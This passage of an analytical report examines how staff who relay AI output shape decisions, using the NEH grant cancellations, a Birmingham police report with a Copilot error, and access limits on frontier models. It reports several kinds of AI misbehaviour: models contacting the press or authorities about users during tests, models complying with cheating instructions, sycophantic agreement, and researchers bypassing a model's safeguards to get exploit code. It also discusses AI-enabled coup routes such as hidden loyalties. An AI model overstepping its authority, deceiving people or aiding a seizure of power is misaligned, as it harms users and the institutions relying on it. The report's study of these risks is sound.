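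The recruiters at a consumer goods firm had the opposite problem from the bank's consultants, because the senior managers they served had never thought much of their judgment. So they displayed the AI's personality scores prominently. When a manager asked whether a score of 59 was good or bad, a recruiter could say that it was low but could not give him the reference point he wanted. The recruiters then spent four months working with the developers on a new automatic report. They chose which employees candidates would be compared with, wrote the score descriptions, and had the report suggest interview questions. One manager then told a candidate, "AI shows us you score low on 'openness to experience'".

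| Setting | What staff could change | What their listeners wanted | What staff ended up doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch police | Which predictions to report, and how | Less detail | Replaced the predictions with their own judgment |
| Bank | The reasons they gave | A believable reason, though few pressed for one | Kept giving reasons of their own |
| Seed company | The reasons they gave | Specific faults in each batch | Learned to interpret the machine's images |
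| Recruitment | The reasons they gave, and later the design of the report | Reference points for the scores | Built their own choices into the AI's report |

Mayer and colleagues conclude that staff explain an AI's decisions better when they deal with the same people repeatedly and so learn what those people need. Most of the bank's customers applied for a loan only once or a few times over several years, and those who doubted the explanation tended to try another bank rather than argue.

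The police case suggests that repeated contact is not enough to make managers ask better questions. The intelligence officers met their managers regularly and learned that the managers needed less information. The supply chain managers probably asked better questions because they had to choose a destination for each batch of seeds and answer to buyers, who complained if the seeds were poor. A minister who expects to defend the port contract in parliament may question Silva more closely than one who only has to sign it.

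Good questions do not guarantee true answers either. Mayer and colleagues studied whether people accepted the explanations, not whether the explanations were correct. The supply chain managers sometimes used the sorters' explanations to blame a buyer for spoiling the seeds and refuse a refund, so both groups had a reason to prefer an explanation that favoured the company.

The recruitment case also shows a weakness in relying on raw output. A senior manager who asked for the AI's full report would have received it unedited, but the recruiters had already chosen its comparisons and descriptions. A gatekeeper who designs the template or writes the standing instructions for an AI advisor can influence every answer in advance.

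### Interviews about generative AI

All the fieldwork described above concerns systems that predict or classify. Research on staff who use generative AI for others is more recent and relies mostly on interviews, so it shows what people say about their work rather than what they do.

Clarke and Joffe (2025), in *Beyond Replacement or Augmentation*, interviewed 17 people at creative agencies. They found that workers assigned roles to tools such as ChatGPT, much as they would delegate to a colleague, and then reworked the output to suit what they assumed colleagues and clients expected. The intelligence officers did the same when they tried to make predictions sound like police work. But creative staff are supposed to shape what they deliver, and advertising clients do not usually want to know what the chatbot first suggested.

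Managers often don't know that there is any AI output to ask for. *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (2025) calls it "shadow adoption" when staff use AI tools without telling their employer, and treats it as a conflict of interest between managers and staff. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) examines 1,250 interview transcripts collected by the AI company Anthropic, covering general professions, creative work and science. It argues that a disclosure rule will not end concealment if it ignores who can inspect the work. Staff will disclose what the rule requires and keep hiding the rest. An intelligence officer could have satisfied such a rule by writing "based on data analysis" at the bottom of the slide.

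The police managers' lack of interest may also be less typical now. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *AI Adoption Is Overloading Your Middle Managers* draws on interviews and describes managers who struggle because their organisations expect them to catch errors in AI output. These managers at least know they should check it, but they get no extra time to do so, and a manager with too much to check may end up approving whatever looks professional.

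Some staff no longer need an intermediary. In *Rethinking Knowledge Brokerage*, Wohlschlegel, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) studied researchers at a large science and technology company who regularly query a language model built for their field. According to the preliminary findings, the model helps them recall simple facts, work out how to approach human experts, and rehearse with a simulated counterpart. It has taken over part of the work of people who used to pass knowledge between departments. These users are experts who can judge many of the answers themselves, which a police manager or a minister often cannot do.

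### What an advisor that answers questions would change

A modern AI advisor would have changed the messenger's job first. Instead of making 168 selections, an officer could have asked it for the ten most important predictions, and the managers might never have seen a list they wanted to ignore. The initial selection would then have depended on what the officer told the advisor to treat as important.

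The interpreters would have benefited most from an AI advisor, because they wanted to know why the system had flagged a place, and an AI advisor will give a reason whenever someone asks. If opacity was the main cause of substitution, these explanations should make it less common, because staff would have less reason to give up on the advisor. But the reason a language model gives may not be what produced its answer. The intelligence officers searched the police files and found the problem with the burglary times because they knew they had no explanation. If they had been given a plausible one, they might have stopped looking.

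The officers could also have told the advisor that a burglar was now in custody, or that cars were not allowed on a certain street, and asked for a new assessment. The data scientists had rejected such suggestions, but a sycophantic AI advisor would probably have accepted them, including the wrong ones.

This would make substitution harder to detect. An officer who already believed that pickpocketing was the main problem could say so in the question, add reports that supported it, and get the advisor to agree. The slide would then accurately report the advisor's conclusion, but the managers would still be hearing the officer's opinion. In the terms used for the port case, framing would have replaced substitution.

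A conversational advisor would remove the technical barrier that put the police managers off, because they could ask it directly why it recommended one neighbourhood over another. Mayer and colleagues similarly expect that generative AI could explain a decision to clients without an expert in between. But it is doubtful that the police managers would have used it, since they looked at their phones even when staff were in the room to answer questions.

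Managers who did want to check what officers told them would find it harder with an AI advisor. The prediction system produced the same map for everyone, so a manager who doubted the officers' slide could have compared it with the map. An AI advisor might answer a manager's own question differently, even if the officer had reported the first answer faithfully.

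## Two documented cases of staff using chatbots for public decisions

Waardenburg could see what the Dutch intelligence officers left out because she observed their department for two and a half years. Outsiders rarely get such a close view of staff who use chatbots, but a lawsuit in New York and a police inspection in England have each provided one. Both concern public decisions from 2025. In each case, material from a chatbot reached the people with formal authority to decide, who apparently did not know where it came from.

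### How ChatGPT came to judge humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US government agency, funds scholars, writers and research institutions. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million, and grant holders and scholarly associations sued. The judge's ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), gives the fullest account of how the government chose which grants to cancel.

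In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), environmental justice or "gender ideology". NEH staff went through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as low, medium, high or not applicable. On 12 March, the agency's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body that Trump created that year. Both men were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, administered grants or assessed humanities projects before joining the administration. They received the staff's ratings the next day.

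Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He then used ChatGPT to find more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had rated not applicable. He submitted 1,162 descriptions, according to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs. For each, he asked the same question: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a "Yes" or "No" and an explanation, in fewer than 120 characters.

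This question was much broader than Trump's order, which directed agencies to identify grantees that had received money "to provide or advance" DEI programmes. A history of racial segregation, for example, relates to diversity but does not advance a DEI programme. Fox did not define DEI in the prompt, and the government admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Each description he gave ChatGPT was only a short summary from the agency's spreadsheet. Cavanaugh testified that neither he nor Fox had looked at the grant applications or project websites.

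ChatGPT frequently flagged projects whose descriptions mentioned history, culture or identity. It linked DEI to a project to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses, because the work would shed light on Jewish thought. It also flagged a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs and a book about American women in Paris. For a history of how the plastics industry got cities to change their building codes, ChatGPT answered "Yes", explained that the industry had influenced officials in favour of plastics, and added "#DEI". That answer is almost 180 characters long, well over Fox's limit, and mentions nothing connected with diversity, so he probably did not read it closely.

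McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that the user wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them. The experiments on wording make this plausible, but the words "at all" alone could explain many of the answers. A researcher could test this by submitting the same descriptions and asking whether each project's main purpose was to promote DEI.

### What became of the agency's own ratings

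NEH staff had distinguished between weak and strong connections to DEI. According to ACLS, Fox took every grant they had flagged and marked it simply as involving DEI, so a "low" rating looked the same as a "high" one. Graeber and colleagues found a similar loss of information when people retold forecasts.

Fox also let ChatGPT add grants that the staff had cleared, but not clear grants that they had flagged. Suppose the staff and ChatGPT would each wrongly flag 20% of unrelated grants, independently of each other. If one flag is enough, 36% of unrelated grants end up on the list (1 − 0.8²), compared with 4% if both have to agree. A second reviewer can therefore add or remove mistakes, depending on how the gatekeeper combines the answers.

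Fox's final lists marked each grant "Yes" or "No" and gave a short "DEI Rationale". He and Cavanaugh presented them to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had produced the rationales, and he later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel. When lawyers showed him examples of the rationales, he rejected several. He said that one mischaracterised a grant for digitising historical books with movable paper flaps by describing it as "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts".

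ChatGPT's answers cannot have determined most of the outcomes, however often it answered "Yes". DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and only about 40 grants from Joe Biden's presidency survived. If all 1,162 grants that Fox submitted were from that period, at least 1,120 or so lost their funding regardless of ChatGPT's answers. Adam Wolfson, another of the agency's leaders, testified that Fox and Cavanaugh had made clear that they were also looking for grants that merely did not fit the new administration's priorities. Just before the cancellations, they added more grants that NEH staff had rated not applicable, including one for teaching about the Holocaust at a Catholic university.

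### Who decided

By law, the NEH chairman awards grants after hearing from a council of private citizens with expertise in the humanities. On 1 April, McDonald asked Fox to spare any project whose rationale showed it had nothing to do with DEI, but wrote in the same email, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox both rejected the recommendation. Fox then sent cancellation letters that carried McDonald's name but came from an address outside the agency.

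McDonald nevertheless testified that he had been "the final decider", and the government argued the same, but McMahon concluded that DOGE had made the decisions. McDonald could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not, and Wolfson admitted that the email was "hard to reconcile" with the government's position. Two other NEH officials had told grant holders at the time that DOGE had cancelled their awards. The agency's leaders may still have had a little influence. A spreadsheet of "grants to keep", which ACLS attributes to McDonald and Wolfson, lists mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

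In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior accepts a subordinate's proposal because the subordinate knows more. McDonald knew enough to object, and did, but he seems to have given way because he expected the cancellations to go ahead without him. The day before his email, Fox had told him that there was "pressure from the top" and asked him to say if he was "no longer interested". Cavanaugh later testified that no such pressure had come from the White House and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. Fox and Cavanaugh were therefore gatekeepers who also took over the decision. If they had told McDonald about ChatGPT, he would have had another argument against the list, but probably no more power to change it.

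### Why the judge treated the answers as the government's own

McMahon ruled on 7 May 2026 that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The government had argued that if anybody had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT, which it described as an "intermediary step". McMahon compared this argument to the excuse of a character played by the comedian Flip Wilson, "The devil made me do it." In her response, quoted by SDNY Blog, which covers the New York federal court, she called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". She said DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, and that nobody had meaningfully reviewed whether the rationales made sense.

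This reasoning makes the government responsible for an AI's answer because its staff chose the question. The use of AI did not itself make the cancellations unlawful, since DOGE would still have lacked authority if Fox had read every application and written each rationale himself. The ruling gives institutions a reason to supervise how staff question a chatbot, but it does not suggest that a decision is safer in court merely because staff made it without one.

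The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* reports that the federal appeals court in New York is considering the equal protection question. The appeals court could also disagree with the lower court about who decided, since McDonald testified that he was the final decider, which supports the government on that point.

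McMahon's view of DOGE's role had changed as she saw more records. In July 2025, before the plaintiffs had obtained any internal documents, she ruled that they had not shown they were likely to prove that DOGE had exceeded its powers. The government then produced 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. After she ordered a proper search in December, it produced about 3,700 more, including the spreadsheet with Fox's prompt and ChatGPT's answers. The main participants testified in January 2026.

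That spreadsheet was close to a query log, although Fox had probably pasted in the answers for convenience rather than to keep a record. It might not show whether he had tried other wordings first. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* reports that the plaintiffs asked for sanctions because Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had used the messaging app Signal for official business without keeping the messages. McDonald testified that he had set his to delete after "a matter of days". The court could see what Fox asked ChatGPT, but perhaps not everything the three men wrote to one another about the grants.

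### The invented match in Birmingham

In the English case, one false sentence in a long report came from a chatbot. The football club Aston Villa was due to play Israel's Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. West Midlands Police advised the city council's safety advisory group, which told Aston Villa not to give Maccabi's supporters any tickets. The home secretary, who is responsible for policing, asked the police inspectorate to examine the advice. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) gives the chief inspector's preliminary views, based on about 200 documents, 20 interviews and video recordings of the group's meetings.

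The police wrote in a report that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. The chief constable told the inspectors that his force had not used AI for the report, and repeated this to a parliamentary committee on 6 January 2026. Somebody else at the force, however, told the inspectors that the claim about the match came from a Microsoft Copilot search, and called it "an AI hallucination". Cooke did not accuse the chief constable of lying. The chief constable may not have known how his staff wrote the report, like the American judges who could not say whether their clerks used AI.

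It would be easy to assume that an invented match led to the ban, but the order of events makes this unlikely.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | The force discusses Maccabi's supporters with Dutch police, who had dealt with serious disorder around a match in Amsterdam in 2024. It later turns against admitting the supporters |
| 7 October | The force gives the safety group an oral briefing, which Cooke found largely accurate |
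| 10 October | The force's senior commander for the match sends the group's chair a letter with inaccurate and one-sided statements |
| 16 October | Officers give another oral briefing, without those errors. The group confirms its advice to admit no away supporters |
| 24 October | The group meets again, and the force supplies the written report that includes the invented match |
| 23 November | The *Sunday Times* questions the accuracy of the force's information |

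The group's chair had asked for the written report after public criticism of the ban, and intended it to support "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The group had already decided to impose the ban, but the invented match could have influenced whether the group kept it. Cooke does not say that the match appeared in the letter of 10 October. But he does not date the Copilot search, and he thought that inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they settled their recommendation, so the match may have had some influence inside the force before the group read about it.

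### Errors that pointed the same way

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report and traced only one to AI. The report said that 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. The report also said that Maccabi supporters had thrown members of the public into a river, when in fact one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group. It said that several Dutch officers had been injured, but the Dutch police knew of only one, who had lost some hearing.

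All the errors Cooke listed made the trouble in Amsterdam sound worse or the supporters more threatening, except the invented match, which made the supporters look neither better nor worse. Random mistakes would have made them look better in some places and worse in others. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs, had influenced both the content and the strength of the force's advice. He found no evidence that antisemitism played a part, and described imbalances in what the force told its officers and the public as carelessness rather than deliberate distortion.

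The force had also made it less likely that anyone would contradict it. It apparently did not consult police in other countries where Maccabi had played since its match in Amsterdam, and it spoke to the local Jewish community only after recommending the ban. Some material in the written report had not gone through the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the match did not help prepare the report. An intelligence officer with no stake in the recommendation might have looked up the West Ham match.

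The safety group was formally responsible for giving the advice, but Cooke thought the police made their case so emphatically that its members had "little or no option but to accept" it. The force sent an unusually large number of senior officers to the meetings. Like the port minister, the group's members depended on people who knew far more about the subject than they did, though they could at least question the officers in person.

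### Where each failure occurred

The six points at which Silva and Brandt could influence their minister also apply to these cases. Several of the police failures involved human sources rather than Copilot.

| Point | Failure | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | Fox asked whether projects related "at all" to a term he left undefined | The prompt in his spreadsheet |
| Context supplied | Fox submitted only short descriptions. The police apparently asked only Dutch colleagues about the supporters | Cavanaugh's testimony; the inspectors' interviews and documents |
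| Choice of model | Somebody at the force used Copilot for a fact that a list of fixtures would have settled | An interview with somebody at the force |
| Repetition and choice among answers | Fox sought a second verdict only on grants that NEH staff had cleared | The staff's ratings and Fox's lists |
| Shortening and rewording | Fox merged three levels of concern into one. The police exaggerated what happened in Amsterdam and failed to cut the invented match | Fox's lists; official Dutch reports and interviews with Dutch commanders |
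| Statement of the source | Nobody told McDonald about ChatGPT. The chief constable denied that his force had used AI | McDonald's testimony; the interview about Copilot |

The evidence about ChatGPT is much better than that about Copilot. Cooke's letter gives one person's explanation of the error but includes neither the question to Copilot nor its answer, so a reader cannot tell whether the question assumed a recent match in Britain, or whether somebody removed a warning that Copilot gave.

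The force also had no recording of the video meeting with the Dutch police, and the officer who attended it threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email. The inspectors therefore could not establish exactly what the Dutch had told him. But the safety group's meetings were recorded, which let the inspectors separate the largely accurate oral briefings from the inaccurate written report. Without those recordings, they would have found it harder to rule out the invented match as the reason for the ban.

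### How much the chatbots changed

The idea does not seem to have come from a chatbot in either case. Fox and Cavanaugh were looking for grants to cancel before ChatGPT assessed any. On the day they first met the agency's leaders, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 Biden-era grants with about $322 million still to pay. McDonald testified that the aim was to "start afresh". The police had initially wanted to accommodate Maccabi's supporters, and Cooke attributes their change of mind to the meeting with Dutch officers and the official Dutch reports.

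ChatGPT made it quicker to produce a separate reason for each grant. If Fox had spent five minutes on each of the 1,162 descriptions, he would have needed about 97 hours, or 12 eight-hour days. He had only 14 working days from the day he received the staff's ratings to the day the first letters went out. The individual rationales made a mass cancellation look as though somebody had considered each project. They were apparently for people inside the government, including McDonald, since one version of the letter gave general reasons such as the president's agenda.

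Both cases became public because something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often chatbots distort decisions. The cancelled grants led to a lawsuit in which a judge could force the government to hand over documents, and a national newspaper investigated the police report. If Copilot had returned a real match, an inspector would have had little reason to ask where the sentence came from.

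Fox had control because he held the list and sent the letters, and the police had influence because they supplied the risk assessment. Neither relied on scarce access to AI, since ChatGPT and Copilot were both widely available. McDonald could have put any of the descriptions to ChatGPT himself, and a member of the safety group could have looked up West Ham's past matches in a minute. But McDonald had no reason to compare ChatGPT's answers with the spreadsheet, because he did not know that ChatGPT had written the answers in it.

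## Who may query the strongest AI models, and whom the models serve

Justin Fox and the police in Birmingham used chatbots that almost anybody could use. But the developers of some of the strongest AI models, and sometimes the US government, decide which customers may use them. If this leaves an institution with only a few permitted users, they become gatekeepers who report the model's answers to everyone else.

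### The release limits of June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was already limiting access to one of them. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, to about 50 organisations so that they could secure important systems. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that Anthropic would add about 150 more.

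On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of the same partners, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either version, in the United States or abroad. The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off. Two weeks later OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, including the flagship Sol, to only about 20 customers.

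| Model | Government limit began | Who had access during it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 12 June | Nobody | Open to everyone again on 1 July, after 19 days |
| Mythos 5 | 12 June | Nobody until 26 June, then some US organisations | Export controls lifted on 30 June, but Anthropic still vetted users |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | About 20 customers | Public release on 9 July, after 13 days |

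Accounts differ on who chose the customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had to approve each one. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* said that the company was starting with a small group at the government's request and had told the government who was in it. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its situation voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. But OpenAI had just seen a rival lose two products and may not have felt free to refuse.

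The order against Anthropic also affected similar organisations differently. The security companies Dragos and Cisco kept their access to the earlier preview model, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost it (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). Congresswoman Lori Trahan objected to officials choosing "company by company" who got the newest model (AsiaOne, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

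### Permission for an organisation and permission for a person

The remaining limits mostly concern cybersecurity. Anthropic's general models block most advanced security work, and customers who need it must apply for one of three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the conditions.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Protecting systems, for example by analysing malicious software | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
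| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | High-risk tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 |

All three tiers include the Mythos models, so access is much wider than it was in June. An independent researcher with a paid account and a passport can apply for the first tier, and Anthropic aims to reply within two days. OpenAI also reserves unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models for vetted researchers and partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

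An approved organisation still has to decide which of its people may query the models. In a large organisation, an administrator assigns access by role or by workspace. If an organisation in the two upper tiers uses Anthropic's developer console, every administrator counts towards its limit, and all its workspaces lose access if it exceeds that limit. A bank with 25 places will therefore probably give them to engineers rather than its chief executive. If 200 organisations each filled 25 places, only 5,000 people worldwide could query the models on the least restricted terms. On a small-team plan, every user gets access, so the rules create no gatekeeper.

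Anthropic also lets security firms offer what it calls a managed service, in which the firm's staff use Claude to do security work for a customer who "never prompts the model or sees its raw output". If the port ministry hired such a firm to test the port's control systems, the firm would choose the questions and write the findings, and the minister could not ask for the full answers. The rule is sensible because raw output about a flaw could help an attacker. But a firm that also sells repairs has a reason to exaggerate the flaws.

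An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed reasons an organisation may not qualify at all. For example, Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they may pass the capabilities on.

None of this would stop a minister from asking a model about a port contract, because general models can appraise contracts and are sold to the public. For most policy advice, secrecy rules and habit are therefore more likely than developers' rules to leave a few people in control of what the models are asked.

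### Chatbots for whole government departments

Many governments have opened chatbots to ordinary staff. The US Department of Health and Human Services made ChatGPT available to all its employees in September 2025. That December, the Pentagon opened its GenAI.mil platform to about three million military and civilian staff, starting with Google's Gemini, and two months later it reported 1.1 million users. GPT-5.6 was available for US government work by early August 2026, less than a month after its public release (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*).

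The Pentagon's figure means that more than a third of those eligible had tried the platform. It includes both people who logged in once and people who use it every day, and it doesn't show how many of them were generals. Like the surveys of use by rank, it also can't show how often a senior official still gets answers through an assistant.

GenAI.mil opened for unclassified work, so an officer could ask it to summarise a regulation but could not give it a secret war plan. Access has therefore spread fastest for work in which gatekeepers already had little power, because anyone could look up the information themselves.

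### Who gets a model before its release

Government testers get some models before the public does. The main US testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. By May 2026 every major US developer had agreed to let CAISI test models before release, and it had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

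On 2 June President Trump ordered agencies to build a more formal system. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* says the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency must develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The scheme is voluntary, and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in August the White House had no plans to publish its details. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA, which is a spy agency as well as a tester, wants access to "all" AI models.

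These testers are also gatekeepers, because senior officials who must decide whether to object to a release will mostly know an unreleased model through the testers' reports. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* that the commerce and treasury secretaries took part in the review of GPT-5.6, which ran through CAISI. If a tester wrote only that the model had found a dangerous flaw, the secretaries would not know how many attempts the model needed or whether an older model could also find the flaw.

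The order of 12 June shows why such details matter. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting a flaw. Anthropic later tested older and weaker models, and all of them could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, told reporters that almost nobody in his field saw a factual basis for the order. Fable 5 had been on public sale for three days, so the officials behind the order could have tried it themselves, but it is unknown whether any of them did.

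Developers' own staff get models even earlier. Axios reported that OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 with the government for a month before the limited release, so some employees must have had it at least six weeks before the public. A chief executive at such a company can query the model himself, so he hardly needs a gatekeeper. Regulators, legislators and possibly the company's own board depend on what the company tells them. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research warned that a company could gain a great deal of power by using its best systems internally, without outsiders noticing.

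### Exclusive access and the seizure of power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar gave the strongest version of this warning in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought. They start from the fact that nobody has ever seized a country alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep the government running, and any of them may refuse. If AI systems could do that work, the dictator would need far fewer people to cooperate.

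Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Somebody could build a hidden loyalty into systems that other people rely on. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than any rival's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. They propose that developers address the third danger by sharing powerful capabilities with several independent groups, so that no faction gets an advantage that the others can neither match nor foresee. They also want rules that forbid AI systems from helping with a coup, and checks for hidden loyalties.

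One objection is that limits on access also prevent harm. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) argues that the skills a security team needs to find and fix a flaw also help a criminal exploit it. Mythos, for example, needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in Windows. But OpenAI objected that government control of access keeps the best tools from defenders too. Preventing harm and sharing access conflict less than they seem to, because several accountable bodies, such as a legislature and a court as well as a president's office, can be given a capability without giving it to everyone.

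A second objection is that advice alone does not confer power. An AI advisor cannot command a battalion or sign a contract, and someone who gets brilliant plans from it still has to persuade other people to carry them out. Lord Cherwell's calculation mattered because Churchill trusted him and the air force already wanted to bomb cities. Fox could cancel grants because he controlled the list and the letters. The scenarios Davidson and colleagues describe depend heavily on AI systems that act. The objection is therefore convincing for a system that only answers questions, although good advice could help a person reach a position of command.

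The advantage of restricted access also depends on how far ahead the model is. Thirteen days with GPT-5.6 would help a plotter little if rivals had a model nearly as good. A company that kept a much stronger model to itself for a year would have a more serious advantage. The June limits were short, and no evidence has emerged that anyone used them to gain political power.

An analyst who controls access to the advisor can have influence without seizing power, because a minister who accepts what the analyst writes gives the analyst real authority over that decision. Sharing access among institutions does not solve this problem. If three ministries each get the same advisor but let only three analysts use it, all three ministers still depend on their analysts.

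### What a model owes to the people around it

Developers publish rules for how their models should treat the people in a conversation. OpenAI calls its rules the *Model Spec*, and Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. The two documents differ in detail but rank people in much the same way.

| Party | In the port case | What the developer's rules promise |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The AI company | Its own rules come first |
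| The organisation deploying the model | The ministry, through standing instructions | The model follows them within the developer's rules |
| The person typing | Silva or Brandt | The model helps with requests that fit the ministry's instructions |
| Third parties | The minister | Honesty and consideration, but no right to give instructions |

The minister is in the bottom row, even though the advice is for her. If Silva pastes in a note from the minister asking for a balanced view, the model should treat it as information under OpenAI's rules, because quoted text has no authority by default. The model will probably still consider her request, but only because Silva chose to include it.

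The ministry could help the minister by giving the advisor standing instructions, for instance that its answers are for the minister and that every estimate needs a range. If an analyst's request conflicts with the ministry's instructions, the model should follow the ministry. This helps only if someone other than the analysts writes the instructions. The recruiters who designed their own AI report had no instructions from others to limit them.

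Anthropic also protects users from the organisation that deploys the model. A business may restrict what Claude discusses, but it may not turn Claude against users' basic interests. This protection makes sense for a bank's customers, but in a ministry the user is an analyst, who needs it less than the minister does.

### Whether a model would refuse to mislead the institution

Suppose Silva asks the advisor to make the strongest case for approving the contract. Under Anthropic's constitution, arguing a side on request does not count as lying, and ministries have good reasons to want such arguments. But Silva deceives people if she then presents the argument as the advisor's balanced assessment.

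A model should be more reluctant if Silva asks it to hide the possible loss from the minister. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude would weigh the harm to the minister and the public against her reasons. The constitution also forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power, which is far more serious than writing a misleading page about a port. One reason for that ban is that people who refuse to cooperate have historically been a check on such attempts.

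Experiments suggest that models often go along with smaller deceptions. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, by Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025), describes a task in which people earned more by reporting higher dice rolls. Language models mostly complied with instructions to cheat outright, while human agents usually did not. General reminders to be honest had limited effect, and an explicit ban on cheating in that task worked best. The models tested are no longer current, and misreporting a dice roll does little visible harm, so a newer model might object more readily to deceiving a minister.

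In Greubel and colleagues' experiment a chatbot promoted the worse fund, and in Bertran and colleagues' experiment models looked for supportive results. These models likewise served whoever wrote their instructions. Neither team told the models that an employee was misleading an employer, but that would be easy to test. A researcher could give a model the port file, ask it more and more frankly to leave out the possible loss, and record when it objects.

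Even a model that always refused such requests would mainly stop gatekeepers who reveal their intent, because it would rarely recognise the deception otherwise. An honest analyst and a dishonest one could send exactly the same prompt. An analyst can influence a brief at six points, and the model typically has evidence about only two or three of them. It receives the question and the context, and it may help shorten the answer. It usually doesn't know that Silva has already asked four times, that she has also asked another model, or what she finally includes in the brief.

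A model that did suspect something could report it, but that is risky too. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 sometimes contacted the press or the authorities about apparent wrongdoing by its users when testers gave it access to email and told it to act boldly. Anthropic did not want this, because a model that knows only part of the story may accuse the wrong person. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic now tells the model to rule out such reporting for the time being unless someone with the authority to do so has approved a channel for it. Without such a channel, Claude can raise its objections with Silva but won't alert the minister.

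Training a model to put human control above everything else would not help the minister either. This might reduce the danger that an AI will escape control, but a gatekeeper is one of the humans in control, so a perfectly obedient model would do what Silva asked.

### Agents loyal to their users

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, proposed AI agents that act only in their user's interest, not in the interest of the companies that run AI systems. Such an agent could run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, where the user could see what it does. They argue that such agents would require public access to computing power and to capable models that no platform company owns, common technical standards, and rules that stop large companies from shutting out competitors.

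Kapoor and colleagues worry about companies that steer shoppers and readers, but their classification of intermediaries also fits gatekeepers well. They ask whether an intermediary represents one side or goes back and forth between two, whose interests it advances, and how far it shapes what the two sides can do. A ministry employs Silva to represent the minister. If she wants the contract approved for reasons of her own, she advances interests other than the minister's. Because the minister has no other contact with the advisor, Silva also determines what the minister can learn from it.

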